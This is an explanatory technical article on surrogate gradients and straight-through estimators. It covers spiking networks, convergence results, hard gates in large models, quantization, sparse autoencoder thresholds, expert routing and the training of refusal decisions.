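The smoothing introduces a bias, so even the average gradient over infinitely many runs differs from the true derivative. With the hard threshold, a small change in $p$ occasionally flips the output from 0 to 1, whereas the smoothed version changes the output slightly on every run. The two have the same average effect only if the rest of the network responds linearly to the unit. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for the straight-through estimator,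 which is unbiased when the loss is linear in the discrete output. A refinement called ReinMax is also exact for quadratic losses.

The true derivative depends only on the loss at 0 and 1, the only values a unit can send, whereas the surrogate estimator uses the slope of the loss at those values. For example, $h$ and $h^2$ are equal at 0 and 1 but have different slopes there. Part of a surrogate update therefore depends on how later layers would respond to values between 0 and 1, which the unit never sends.

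### Removing the noise

A noiseless network differs from this theory because it produces only one pattern of spikes for each input, so there is no averaging over patterns. Gygax and Zenke found that the resulting bias is often small. The slope also differs. The surrogate that matches a hard threshold would be infinitely steep, but training with very steep surrogates is unstable, so engineers choose a flatter curve that doesn't match exactly.

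Measuring the effect of this choice requires a true gradient for comparison, but a network of hard thresholds has no useful gradient. Gygax and Zenke therefore built a small smooth network with steep sigmoids in the forward pass and flatter ones in the backward pass. As the forward sigmoids get steeper, the network gets closer to one with hard thresholds.

### A surrogate gradient with the wrong sign

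In the smooth network, an input $x$ feeds one unit, which feeds two others, which feed the output:

$$g = \sigma_{100}(wx), \quad h_1 = \sigma_{100}(v_1 g), \quad h_2 = \sigma_{100}(v_2 g), \quad y = \sigma_{100}(u_1 h_1 + u_2 h_2)$$

The subscript 100 is the true slope, and the surrogate uses a slope of 25. The weights are $w = 0$, $v_1 = 0.05$, $v_2 = 0.1$, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$, and the input is 1. Raising $w$ raises $g$, which pushes the output up through $h_1$ and down through $h_2$. The sign of the derivative with respect to $w$ depends on which path is stronger:

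$$u_1 v_1\, s_\beta(v_1 g) + u_2 v_2\, s_\beta(v_2 g), \qquad s_\beta(z) = \sigma_\beta(z)\,(1-\sigma_\beta(z))$$

All the other factors in the derivative are positive. With $w = 0$, $g$ is 0.5, so the two middle units receive 0.025 and 0.05. The rounded results are:

| Slope used | Path through $h_1$ | Path through $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, 100 | +0.0035 | −0.0007 | +0.0028 |
| Surrogate, 25 | +0.0114 | −0.0173 | −0.0060 |

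The true derivative is positive and the surrogate is negative. On the steep curve, $h_2$ is already almost fully on, so a change in $g$ hardly affects it. On the flatter curve, $h_2$ appears able to rise much further, so its larger weight determines the surrogate's sign. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.01 lifts the output from about 0.001 to about 0.08. Training that followed the surrogate to raise the output would lower $w$ instead, and the output would fall.

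At these weights, any surrogate slope below about 42 gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The sign can be wrong only if at least two paths have opposite effects. In a single chain of units, every surrogate derivative is positive, so the surrogate can get the gradient's size wrong but not its sign.

Gygax and Zenke chose these numbers to produce a flip, so the example proves that no general guarantee exists, but it doesn't show that flips are common. Surrogate gradients may be less reliable in deep networks. Van den Berghe and colleagues show mathematically that replacing the slope at each layer distorts both the size and the direction of the update, and that these errors accumulate on the way back to the first layer. This fits their measurements, described earlier, of updates that became nearly random in early layers.

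### The closed-loop test

A wrong sign at one point would matter less if the surrogate gradient were the true gradient of some other, smoother loss, because training would then move toward a minimum of that loss. Gygax and Zenke tested whether such a loss could exist.

The test relies on the fact that a true gradient, multiplied by each small step and summed around any closed loop in weight space, gives zero, just as a hiker's climbs and descents cancel out on a walk that ends where it began. Gygax and Zenke moved the weights of their small network around a circle and summed the derivatives of its output in this way. The true derivatives summed to zero, but the surrogate ones did not. Finer steps didn't remove the discrepancy, so it wasn't a numerical error. The surrogate gradient is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any function.

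Two weights are enough to see why. Take a unit that fires when $w \ge 0$ and passes its spike on through a weight $v$, so that the output is $v\,H(w)$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $H(w)$, which needs no surrogate. For $w$, the surrogate derivative is $v\,h(w)$, where $h$ is the slope of a sigmoid with $\beta = 10$. Now follow a rectangle on which the unit always fires:

| Step | Change in the real output | Change according to the surrogate gradient |
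|---|---|---|
| Raise $w$ from 0.1 to 0.5, with $v = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Raise $v$ from 0 to 1, with $w = 0.5$ | +1 | +1 |
| Lower $w$ from 0.5 to 0.1, with $v = 1$ | 0 | −0.26 |
| Lower $v$ from 1 to 0, with $w = 0.1$ | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.26 |

The inconsistency comes from using a step function in the forward pass and a smooth curve in the backward pass. In soft-forward training, which uses the sigmoid in both passes, the second and fourth steps would contribute +0.99 and −0.73, and the total would be zero.

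This result corrects the 2019 article that popularised surrogate gradients, in which Neftci and colleagues, including Zenke, described the surrogate gradient as the gradient of a "virtual surrogate loss". They trained a classifier with two hidden units and drew a straight line through weight space from its initial to its final weights. The real loss had flat plateaus along this line. Adding up the surrogate gradient along the same line, and scaling the result to fit the real loss at both ends, gave a smooth curve. But this construction works for almost any update rule, because a path along a single line never closes a loop. The curve therefore illustrates one path fairly but doesn't show that a loss exists over the whole weight space.

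When a surrogate gradient isn't the gradient of any loss, the usual argument that small enough steps must keep reducing the loss doesn't apply. Updates could in principle cycle, or stop somewhere that isn't a minimum. Gygax and Zenke conclude that surrogate gradients generally reduce the loss but needn't find a local minimum. They don't regard every deviation from the gradient as a defect, since a network with hard thresholds couldn't learn without one. Someone who needs the stronger guarantee can start from a smooth loss, but will then be optimising a smoothed version of the problem.

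### Switching the noise on and off

If noise justifies the surrogate, how much does a trained network depend on the noise? Gygax and Zenke trained spiking networks with three hidden layers on recordings of spoken digits in English and German, 20 classes in all. Some networks fired with escape noise and others used a hard threshold. They trained each version from six different sets of random initial weights.

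The noisy networks reached 97.2% accuracy on validation data, compared with 94.7% for the noiseless ones. On test recordings from speakers who didn't appear in the training data, the scores were 85.1% and 84.3%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Gygax and Zenke also tested each type of network under the other condition. Networks trained with noise worked equally well without it, but networks trained without noise did poorly when their firing was noisy.

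A plausible explanation is that a network trained on one fixed spike pattern per input comes to rely on that exact pattern, while a network trained with noise has to handle many. Gygax and Zenke suggest that noisy training might help because averaging over patterns reduces the bias of the updates, or because the noise discourages overfitting, much as randomly dropping units does in ordinary networks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two effects. It also doesn't test the matching rule, because these networks combined sigmoid noise with a fast-sigmoid surrogate.

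In a second experiment, the noise and the surrogate did match in the hidden layer. Gygax and Zenke trained networks to turn a fixed random input into 200 precisely timed spike trains that together formed a picture of an Oxford library. The noiseless network was slightly better at hitting the exact millisecond, but a measure that tolerates small timing errors showed no difference. The noisy network became less noisy as it learned, because larger weights push potentials further from the cutoff, where firing is more predictable.

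These results offer some support for training a threshold with noise and then switching the noise off for deployment. But they come from one type of network and one classification task, and switching off the noise can cause problems. Bengio and colleagues had to retune the cutoff of their gates after doing so.

### When the straight-through estimator converges

A surrogate gradient can lower the loss if it points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient of the loss. Mathematicians have proved several results of this kind for the straight-through estimator, but only for networks with at most one layer of threshold units. The proofs therefore don't cover networks with multiple threshold layers, where the sign flip occurred.

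Yin and colleagues gave the first such proof for a network with two trained layers. Their network applies one set of weights $w$ to several patches of the input, turns each result into 0 or 1 with a hard threshold, and adds these up using output weights $v$. They assumed an unlimited supply of inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and labels produced by a network of the same form with the correct weights $w^*$ and $v^*$.

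Unlimited data solves the problem of flatness. The loss on any single input is still a staircase, but a small change in $w$ alters the decision on a small share of all possible inputs, so the average loss has a real slope. Yin and colleagues compared this slope with the expected update for three versions of the estimator. The identity version always passes the error signal through. The ReLU version passes it only when the score is positive, and the clipped version only when the score lies between 0 and 1. For the ReLU version, the inner product of the expected surrogate gradient with the true one is

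$$\frac{\sin\theta}{2(\sqrt{2\pi})^3\,\|w\|}\,(v^\top v^*)^2 \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. It is never negative, so the update never points against the true slope on average. With a small enough learning rate, and weights that don't shrink to zero, the loss falls steadily and training settles at a local minimum or a saddle point. The clipped version has the same guarantee. Neither is certain to reach the best solution.

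The identity version has an inner product twice as large, but it can fail because its update doesn't shrink to zero at a local minimum where $w$ points in exactly the wrong direction. Training approaches this minimum and then moves away again, and the loss rises. A surrogate gradient therefore has to vanish where the true gradient does, as well as point in a good direction on average.

Yin and colleagues then trained deeper networks whose activations take a few discrete levels. These were the validation accuracies:

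| Network | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, 2 bits | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

Training the 4-bit ResNet-20 with the identity version raised the loss within 20 epochs, even with a tiny learning rate and a start from the good solutions that the other two versions had found. This supports the theory. But the ReLU column shows that a convergence proof for the small network is not a reliable guide even to a 20-layer network, because the ReLU version has such a proof and still failed almost as badly as the identity version on the 2-bit ResNet-20.

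### How much data the guarantee needs

*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) replaces the unlimited data with a finite sample. The network still has thresholds, but its first-layer weights can now take only two values, and its output weights are fixed and known. Training updates a continuous number for each binary weight and uses that number's sign in the forward pass. The inputs are again Gaussian, and a hidden network with binary weights produces the labels.

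Let $n$ be the number of inputs to each threshold unit and $N$ the number of training examples. Whenever a binary weight has the wrong sign, the surrogate gradient pulls the underlying real-valued weight towards the correct sign, with a strength proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The finite sample adds an error of up to about $\sqrt{n/N}$. The ratio of error to pull is therefore about $n/\sqrt{N}$, which is small only when $N$ is well above $n^2$.

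Averaging the binary weights over training and rounding the result recovers the correct weights with a sample of order $n^2$. The stronger guarantee that training repeatedly gets every weight correct at once takes a sample of order $n^4$. In simulations, both required sample sizes seemed to grow roughly as $n^2$, so the $n^4$ bound is probably larger than necessary.

Jeong and colleagues note that in a language model $n$ would correspond to the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a length of 4,096, $n^2$ is about 17 million and $n^4$ about 280 trillion, before any constants. If the output weights are spread evenly over $m$ tokens, both bounds also grow with $m^2$. A large training run might have enough samples for the $n^2$ bound, but the other assumptions would still fail, including the assumption that a hidden binary network produced the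 text.

When the labels are noisy, the network's output differs from them even if every weight is correct, so the surrogate gradient isn't zero. The continuous numbers keep moving until one changes sign, and the network leaves the optimum. Jeong and colleagues proved that it returns and leaves infinitely often, with a probability of at least about one half over the choice of training data. They consider this useful because it keeps the binary weights from freezing too early. However, the final weights of a run may be worse than those from a few updates before.

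The guarantee depends on the inputs in practice too. When inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, or set to 0 or 1 by coin flips, training rarely found an optimal solution, and more data didn't help. Normalising the inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation helped considerably. Normalised coin flips still look nothing like a bell curve, so centring and scaling seem to matter more than the exact shape of the distribution. Normalisation also helped a small binary network on MNIST, whose training accuracy stalled at around 30% without it and reached about 96% with it.

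Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, followed the whole course of training in a simpler case, a linear model with rounded weights and inputs. They let the number of inputs grow without limit, again with Gaussian data, and used each example once. The error on new data typically plateaus and then drops sharply, and the length of the plateau depends on the range of values the rounding allows. A long plateau therefore doesn't prove that the estimator has failed. Their model has no threshold units between its input and output, so the timing doesn't apply to spiking networks or gates.

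### A special case with a real loss

*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, September 2026) drops the assumptions that the inputs are Gaussian and that a hidden network generates the labels. It studies the identity version of the straight-through estimator in a two-layer classifier with fixed output weights and trained weights that start at zero. The classifier is trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a set margin, and the network is wide enough that every correctly classified example meets that margin.

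Under these conditions every hidden unit's weights remain a scaled copy, with a plus or minus sign, of a single vector $u$. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the straight-through update is then exactly a descent step on

$$F(u) = \max(0,\, -y\,u^\top x).$$

This is a real, convex loss, so every local minimum is global, but it isn't the network's own loss. It doesn't contradict the closed-loop test, because that test rules out a loss over the whole weight space, and Ying's loss describes the updates only along the path that starts from zero.

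Having a real loss made it possible to analyse stability, meaning how much the learned weights change when one training example is replaced. Ying shows that after $n^2$ updates, where $n$ is now the number of examples, the averaged weights come within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best achievable value of $F$ on new data. If a straight boundary separates the two classes with margin $\gamma$, and no input is longer than $R$, a single pass through the data gives an expected error rate of at most $R^2/(\gamma^2 n)$. The proof establishes this last bound for weights picked from a random point in training, but not for the final weights.

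These guarantees apply to a network that, despite its hidden layer, makes the same decisions as a single linear classifier. Its update rule is Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. A large model starts from random weights and has many layers that learn different things, so the copies of $u$ would never form.

Ying also gives an example in which average stability does not make an individual decision stable. Two training sets differ only in their first example, which is $(1, 0)$ in one and $(0, 1)$ in the other. Every remaining example is $(0.71, 0.71)$, and all the labels are +1. After the first update, each network classifies all its training data correctly, so training changes nothing more. But the two networks give opposite answers for the input $(0.71, -0.71)$. If the output were a decision to refuse, replacing one training example would have reversed it for that input, however many other examples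 the two sets shared.

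## Training hard gates inside large models

The convergence proofs for surrogate gradients cover small networks and simplified data, but engineers also train hard decisions inside large language models. Many of these models contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Some models have gates that control which earlier tokens stay in memory. Rounding a model's weights to a few permitted values to shrink the model is also a hard decision. Surrogate gradients are one of several ways to train such decisions.

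### Four ways to train a gate

A gate computes a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ from its input $a$. Let $h$ now be the gate's output, 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. Every training method has to supply a slope for $a$, which backpropagation carries to the weights that produced $a$.

| Method | Gate's output during training | Slope used for $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | Hard, 0 or 1 | $\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,p(1-p)$ |
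| Soft, hardened later | $p$ at first, then 0 or 1 | $\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\,p(1-p)$ while soft |
| Score-function | Hard, 1 with probability $p$ | $(h-p)\,L$ |
| Imitation | $p$, compared with a label $t$ | $p-t$ |

The straight-through method, a form of hard-forward training, adds almost no computation. When a gate multiplies a unit's output $u$, as in the networks of Ale and colleagues, $\partial L/\partial h$ is the error signal at the gated output times $u$. A closed gate therefore gets a useful update only if the software still computes $u$, so skipping closed units to save time also removes the signal that could reopen them. Ale and colleagues penalize every open gate and phase the penalty in gradually, because an early penalty can close units before they have learned anything. On MNIST, about 3% of the units were still active at the end, with no visible loss of accuracy. They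 tested only image networks.

In soft-forward training, the gate stays soft until engineers harden it, either at deployment or earlier, when the rest of the model can still adjust. After hardening, the averages stored in some normalisation layers are out of date, so Ale and colleagues recompute them on a calibration set.

The score-function estimator opens the gate at random and multiplies the resulting loss by $h-p$. (The name uses "score" in a statistical sense, unrelated to the number that a threshold compares with its cutoff.) Bengio and colleagues proved that it is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true slope. The expected loss is $pL(1)+(1-p)L(0)$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is

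$$p(1-p)\,[L(1)-L(0)].$$

The estimator equals $(1-p)L(1)$ with probability $p$ and $-pL(0)$ with probability $1-p$, and these average to the same expression. It needs only the final loss, so it works even when later stages have no derivative, but it is noisy.

Engineers can train a gate by imitation, as an ordinary classifier. They run the full model without gates, record which parts mattered for each input, and use these records as labels for the gate to predict. The usual surrogate loss is cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the gate's logit is exactly $p-t$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $t$ is the label, so this method needs no substitute slope. However, the labels describe what the full model used, which may differ from what a gated model would need.

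### The bias in one gate

Take a gate with $p = 0.5$ and a loss of $3-2h^3$. The loss is 3 when the gate is closed and 1 when it is open, so the true slope is $0.25 \times (1-3) = -0.5$. The methods that use this loss give:

| Method | If closed | If open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score-function, after subtracting 2 from the loss | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
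| Straight-through | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Straight-through without $p(1-p)$ | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Soft gate, with output 0.5 | – | – | −0.375 |

The straight-through average is 50% too large because the method uses the slope of the loss, $-6h^2$, instead of the difference between the loss with the gate open and with it closed. The slope is 0 for a closed gate and −6 for an open one, which averages to −3, but the difference is −2. As in the earlier comparison of $h$ and $h^2$, the error comes from the loss at values between 0 and 1, which a hard gate never takes. With a loss of $3-2h$, which matches the original at 0 and 1, the straight-through average is exactly the correct −0.5. The soft gate's −0.375 is a correct slope, but for a model whose gate is half open.

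Bengio and colleagues state that the straight-through estimator has the right sign when there is only one layer of gates, but this requires a further condition, such as a loss that only falls as the gate opens. Suppose the loss is $3-7h+5h^2$, which is again 3 at 0 and 1 at 1 but dips to 0.55 at $h=0.7$. With $p=0.9$, the true slope is −0.18 and the straight-through average is +0.18. The update would push the gate toward closing when it should be open, because the loss is even lower for a partly open gate.

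The factor $p(1-p)$ changes the relative size of the updates to different gates, but not the sign of any gate's update. It is small for gates that are almost always open or closed, so leaving it out gives those gates relatively larger updates. Bengio and colleagues obtained better results without it.

The score-function estimator is right on average, but in this example it pushes the wrong way whenever the gate opens. Subtracting a well-chosen constant from the loss removes this noise completely for a single gate. In a layer of 2,000 gates, some noise remains because each gate's update uses the overall loss, which also depends on the random choices of the other 1,999. In Bengio and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the score-function gates needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than that of the rest of the network. Their test error was 1.89%, compared with 1.39% for the biased straight-through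 gates. With that many gates, low noise seems to have mattered more than being unbiased, although this was one small task.

### Rounding a model's weights

Quantization-aware training, one of the most common uses of the straight-through estimator, prepares a model for rounded weights. If the permitted values are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the forward pass uses

$$\hat w = \Delta \cdot \text{round}(w/\Delta),$$

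and the backward pass treats rounding as the identity, so the slope for $\hat w$ also updates $w$. Training keeps the precise $w$ in the background. With $\Delta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.34 acts as 0.3. Small updates accumulate in the precise copy until it passes 0.35, and the weight then acts as 0.4.

Each boundary between permitted values is a hard threshold, but crossing one changes the weight by only $\Delta$, whereas opening a gate can switch on an entire sub-network. Most losses are nearly linear over a small step, and the straight-through estimator is accurate when the loss is linear. This may explain why the estimator is dependable for moderate rounding and less so for coarse rounding. Yin and colleagues' results for rounded activations fit this account. With the ReLU version of the estimator, their 20-layer network was far more accurate at 4 bits than at 2.

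Google used quantization-aware training for the 4-bit versions of its Gemma 3 models in 2025. Rounding cut the memory for the 27-billion-parameter model's weights from 54 to about 14 gigabytes. The training lasted around 5,000 steps and combined a straight-through estimator with imitation of the unrounded model, using that model's output probabilities as targets. Later that year, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained the experts in Kimi K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit weights.

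### Learning the cutoff

A gate's cutoff $\tau$ can also be a trained parameter. A small change in $\tau$ changes the decision for a few examples in a large data set, so the average loss has a slope with respect to $\tau$, as in Yin and colleagues' proof.

Let $f(\tau)$ be the density of scores at the cutoff, so that a share $f(\tau)\,d\tau$ of the examples scores between $\tau$ and $\tau + d\tau$. For each example, let $L_1$ be the loss if the gate fires and $L_0$ the loss if it doesn't. Raising the cutoff by $d\tau$ switches the gate off for exactly that share, and the loss on each of those examples changes by $L_0-L_1$. Therefore

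$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d\tau} = f(\tau)\;\mathbb{E}[\,L_0-L_1 \mid s=\tau\,].$$

A small change in the cutoff affects only the decisions on examples with scores near it. If any scores fall at the best cutoff, firing and not firing give the same average loss for those examples.

Hardly any example scores exactly $\tau$, so the density has to come from nearby ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, derive this kind of formula and estimate it from a batch of $N$ examples as

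$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(L_0-L_1)_n\,K\!\left(\frac{s_n-\tau}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

$K$ is a bump with an area of 1, and $\varepsilon$ sets its width. The simplest choice is a flat window that counts every example within $\varepsilon/2$ of the cutoff equally. Suppose the cutoff is 0.4, 200 of 10,000 examples score between 0.35 and 0.45, and the average loss on these examples is 0.3 higher when the gate doesn't fire. The estimated density is $200/(10{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.2$, so the slope is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. Raising the cutoff to 0.41 would switch off the gate for about 20 examples and raise the average loss over all examples by about 0.0006.

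The bump is a surrogate derivative, and in this derivation its width determines which examples around the cutoff contribute to the estimate. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few examples, while a wide one biases it by including examples far from the cutoff, for which the decision may have different consequences. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes the same calculation as local averaging over a batch. The variation between examples provides the smoothing, so no unit has to fire at random.

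### Thresholds inside an interpretability tool

Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed this method for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers a model computes for a token at some layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

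In their version, JumpReLU, every feature has its own threshold $\theta$. A feature with score $z$ contributes

$$z\,H(z-\theta),$$

which is its full score above the threshold and nothing below it. An ordinary rectifier has to compromise here. It either lets through many weak false alarms or subtracts a constant that also shrinks the genuine signals. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a charge $\lambda$ for each active feature. Raising a threshold silences a few barely active features, which makes the reconstruction worse but saves $\lambda$ for each of them. Training settles where the two effects balance.

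A single forward pass doesn't compute both $L_0$ and $L_1$ for an example, so the software again uses a slope in place of the difference. This matters less than it did for the single gate, because examples just above the threshold contribute the open-gate slope and those just below contribute the closed-gate slope. If equal numbers of examples fall on each side, the slopes average to the exact difference for any quadratic loss, such as the reconstruction error.

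Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the surrogate gradient only to the thresholds. The penalty on active features therefore has no direct effect on the other weights, which are trained only to reduce reconstruction error. A window width of 0.001, on data scaled to a mean squared size of 1, worked for several models and layers, and the shape of the bump made little difference. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations at least as faithfully as two other designs with the same number of active features. Five human raters found the features of all three designs about equally interpretable.

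Google's later suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It keeps the straight-through thresholds and the width of 0.001, and also uses the surrogate to penalise features that fire too often. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the suite as a way to audit and debug AI agents, among other uses. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method and width to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, includes JumpReLU among the main designs.

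An auditor who uses one of these tools is therefore relying on thousands of other trained thresholds. A feature that reads zero may have scored just below its cutoff, so its score before thresholding is also worth checking. Features also don't always fire as often as intended. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added before the gates pushed scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. The target was 256 active features, but the two noisiest settings ended with 122 and 203.

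### Expert routing

Expert routing, also called mixture-of-experts, is probably the most common hard gate in large language models. The router gives each expert $E_i$ a weight $p_i$ for the current token, and the layer runs only the $K$ experts with the highest weights:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

*VALSE* (Zhang, 2026) traces the design from early gated models to the Switch Transformer, which uses one expert per token, and to open models such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, has 256 routed experts in most layers. It sends each token to eight of these and to one expert that all tokens share.

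Choosing the top $K$ experts applies a hard threshold whose cutoff varies from token to token. Standard routers train without a surrogate gradient for this step. The router receives an ordinary gradient through the experts that ran, because $p_i$ multiplies expert $i$'s output. Training raises $p_i$ if a larger contribution from that expert would reduce the loss.

This gradient omits the effect of replacing expert $i$ with a different expert, which in the cutoff formula is the density at the boundary times the difference in loss. An expert that the router rarely chooses also gets little training, which makes the router less likely to choose it later. Developers usually counteract this with a balancing rule that spreads tokens across the experts.

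It isn't obvious how much the learned choice contributes. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) cites earlier work by Roller and colleagues in which assigning tokens to experts with a fixed hash function worked as well as using a learned router. Zhang's gates were meant to skip layers for easy inputs, but in a 12-layer prototype, the number of layers used was essentially unrelated to input difficulty (correlation −0.017).

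### Learned gates against random ones

Aquino-Michaels tested the same question for attention, which a Transformer uses to combine information from different tokens by taking a weighted average over every available token. A gate can reduce computation by choosing which tokens to include. Aquino-Michaels trained a language model on Wikipedia text with 31 million parameters, 1.3% of them in the gates. The hard gates kept 64 of 512 positions for each token. Other models had fixed random gates for comparison. The full model without gates had a perplexity of 37.3 (lower is better).

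| What was trained | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, hard gates | 71.22 | 71.24 |
| Whole model, soft gates | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Gates only, soft, on a frozen full model | 37.29 | 46.86 |

The hard gates did no better than random ones because the code selected the top 64 positions without a surrogate gradient, so no gradient reached the supposedly learned gates. The result is not evidence against the straight-through estimator.

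The soft gates did receive gradients, yet after 50,000 steps they beat random gates by only 2.2%. Aquino-Michaels attributes this to routing absorption, in which the rest of the model, with about 80 times as many parameters, adapts to whatever the gates do, so good gates add little. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B are consistent with this explanation. When the model was frozen, perplexity was 31.6 points lower with learned gates than with random ones. When 8 of its 28 layers could adapt, the difference shrank to 6.9 points, mostly because the models with random gates improved.

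The frozen-model figures need some caution because a soft gate can match the full model simply by staying open. A perplexity of 37.29 therefore doesn't show that the gates selected anything useful. Hard deployment is a better test. Aquino-Michaels took two frozen models, one trained without gates and one with soft gates, and trained new gates on each to predict the 64 positions with the most attention. Both sets of gates did this well, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement that peaks at 1) of 0.84 and 0.80. When the gates made hard selections, the model trained without gates had a perplexity of 48.6, close to the 46.0 that perfect selection would give, while the model trained with soft gates had 601.6.

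Accurate gates were not enough, because the second model had come to depend on soft weighting, and switching to hard gates all at once ruined its performance. Training gates by imitation on an ungated model avoided this problem, but the results depended on the labels. On Qwen3-1.7B, where the full model had a perplexity of 11.5, gates that imitated the full attention distribution reached 12.2, while gates that learned only which 64 positions to keep reached 102.8.

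DeepSeek-V3.2 uses imitation on a much larger scale. A small indexer selects which earlier tokens each new token may attend to. DeepSeek first froze the model and trained the indexer to match the model's attention. It then trained the model on the selected tokens while the indexer continued to learn by imitation, separately from the language-modelling loss.

### Hardening a gate before training ends

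Joint training worked much better in *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta. A language model stores a key and a value for every token it processes. Attention uses these two lists of numbers, and the cache that holds them grows with the text and slows the model down. Szilvasy and colleagues added a small predictor that gives each cache entry a utility $u$ between 0 and 1. The deployed model always keeps the entries for the latest 128 tokens, and older entries only if $u \ge \tau$.

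They started from a model that had already trained with full attention, and set the gates almost fully open. During the soft phase, the model adds $\log u$ to an entry's attention score, so a utility of 1 changes nothing and a utility near 0 all but removes the entry. After three quarters of this additional training, they froze the predictor and made the gates hard while the language model continued to learn. For models with long contexts, they spread the change over 500 steps by using

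$$(1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,H(u-\tau)$$

as the gate's output and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They also tried a version with randomly sampled hard gates and a straight-through backward pass. These are the average scores on 16 standard tests for models with about 8 billion parameters:

| Gate training | Full attention | With gates | Change | Older entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, then hard | 0.548 | 0.546 | −0.2% | 33.7% |
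| Sampled hard, straight-through | 0.544 | 0.535 | −1.7% | 25.1% |

The straight-through model also kept fewer entries, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. In ablations on a smaller model, Szilvasy and colleagues found that hard-gated training did only very slightly worse and ran a little faster, because the software could skip closed entries.

The gates closed without any penalty for staying open, only because closing helped, or at least didn't hurt, next-token prediction. This depended on the rest of the model adapting. When Szilvasy and colleagues froze a model with about 1 billion parameters and trained only the gates, 81.8% of the entries stayed, compared with about 25% under joint training. The jointly trained gates also beat methods that prune a frozen model. The best of these, KVZap, raised the prediction loss by 1.23% while keeping 20% of the older entries,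 compared with a 0.46% rise for the jointly trained gates, which kept 11%. However, the two methods used different underlying models, and KVZap's gates were trained on far less data.

This seems to contradict Aquino-Michaels, who got the best hard-gated results by leaving the model frozen. Differences in set-up could explain this. Szilvasy and colleagues began with a capable model and open gates, always kept recent tokens, and gave the model a quarter of the schedule to adjust to hard decisions. Aquino-Michaels trained the small model with soft gates throughout and hardened them only afterwards. Adapting to a gate helps the model if it is deployed with that same gate, but harms it if the gate later changes.

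A good final score still doesn't prove that the gates learned to choose well, since a model might adapt equally well to random gates. Szilvasy and colleagues didn't train a model with random gates, but another of their experiments provides indirect evidence. They built models in which only 18 of 63 attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, could see beyond recent tokens. Choosing the 18 heads whose gates had kept the most entries raised the prediction loss by 0.16% over full attention, while choosing 18 at random raised it by 0.43%. The gates had therefore learned which heads need distant tokens, but this doesn't show that they chose the right tokens within each head.

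## Setting or training a refusal threshold

Training a model or system to refuse requires a surrogate gradient only if the error signal has to pass back through the hard decision to refuse. Most refusals don't require this. Some models write their refusals as ordinary text, some systems put a classifier in front of the model, and others use a gate that changes the model's internal state. Developers can train each of these by other means and set any cutoff afterwards, so a surrogate gradient is useful only if they want to train the cutoff together with everything else.

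### Refusals written as text

A chat model usually declines a request by generating a sentence such as "I can't help with that." The model computes a probability for every next token, and these probabilities change smoothly with its weights. In supervised training, developers supply example refusals and raise their likelihood. In reinforcement learning, the model samples whole responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is the score-function method from the previous section, so training doesn't need to differentiate the choice of a token or the grader's score.

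OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares o3, trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, trained to give the most helpful safe answer. Both models refuse by generating text and have no separate cutoff to train.

The software makes a hard decision when it picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a small difference in probability can determine whether the model refuses or answers. Random sampling can give both results for the same request, much as a noisy neuron near its cutoff sometimes fires and sometimes doesn't. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. On average, the models kept 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding.

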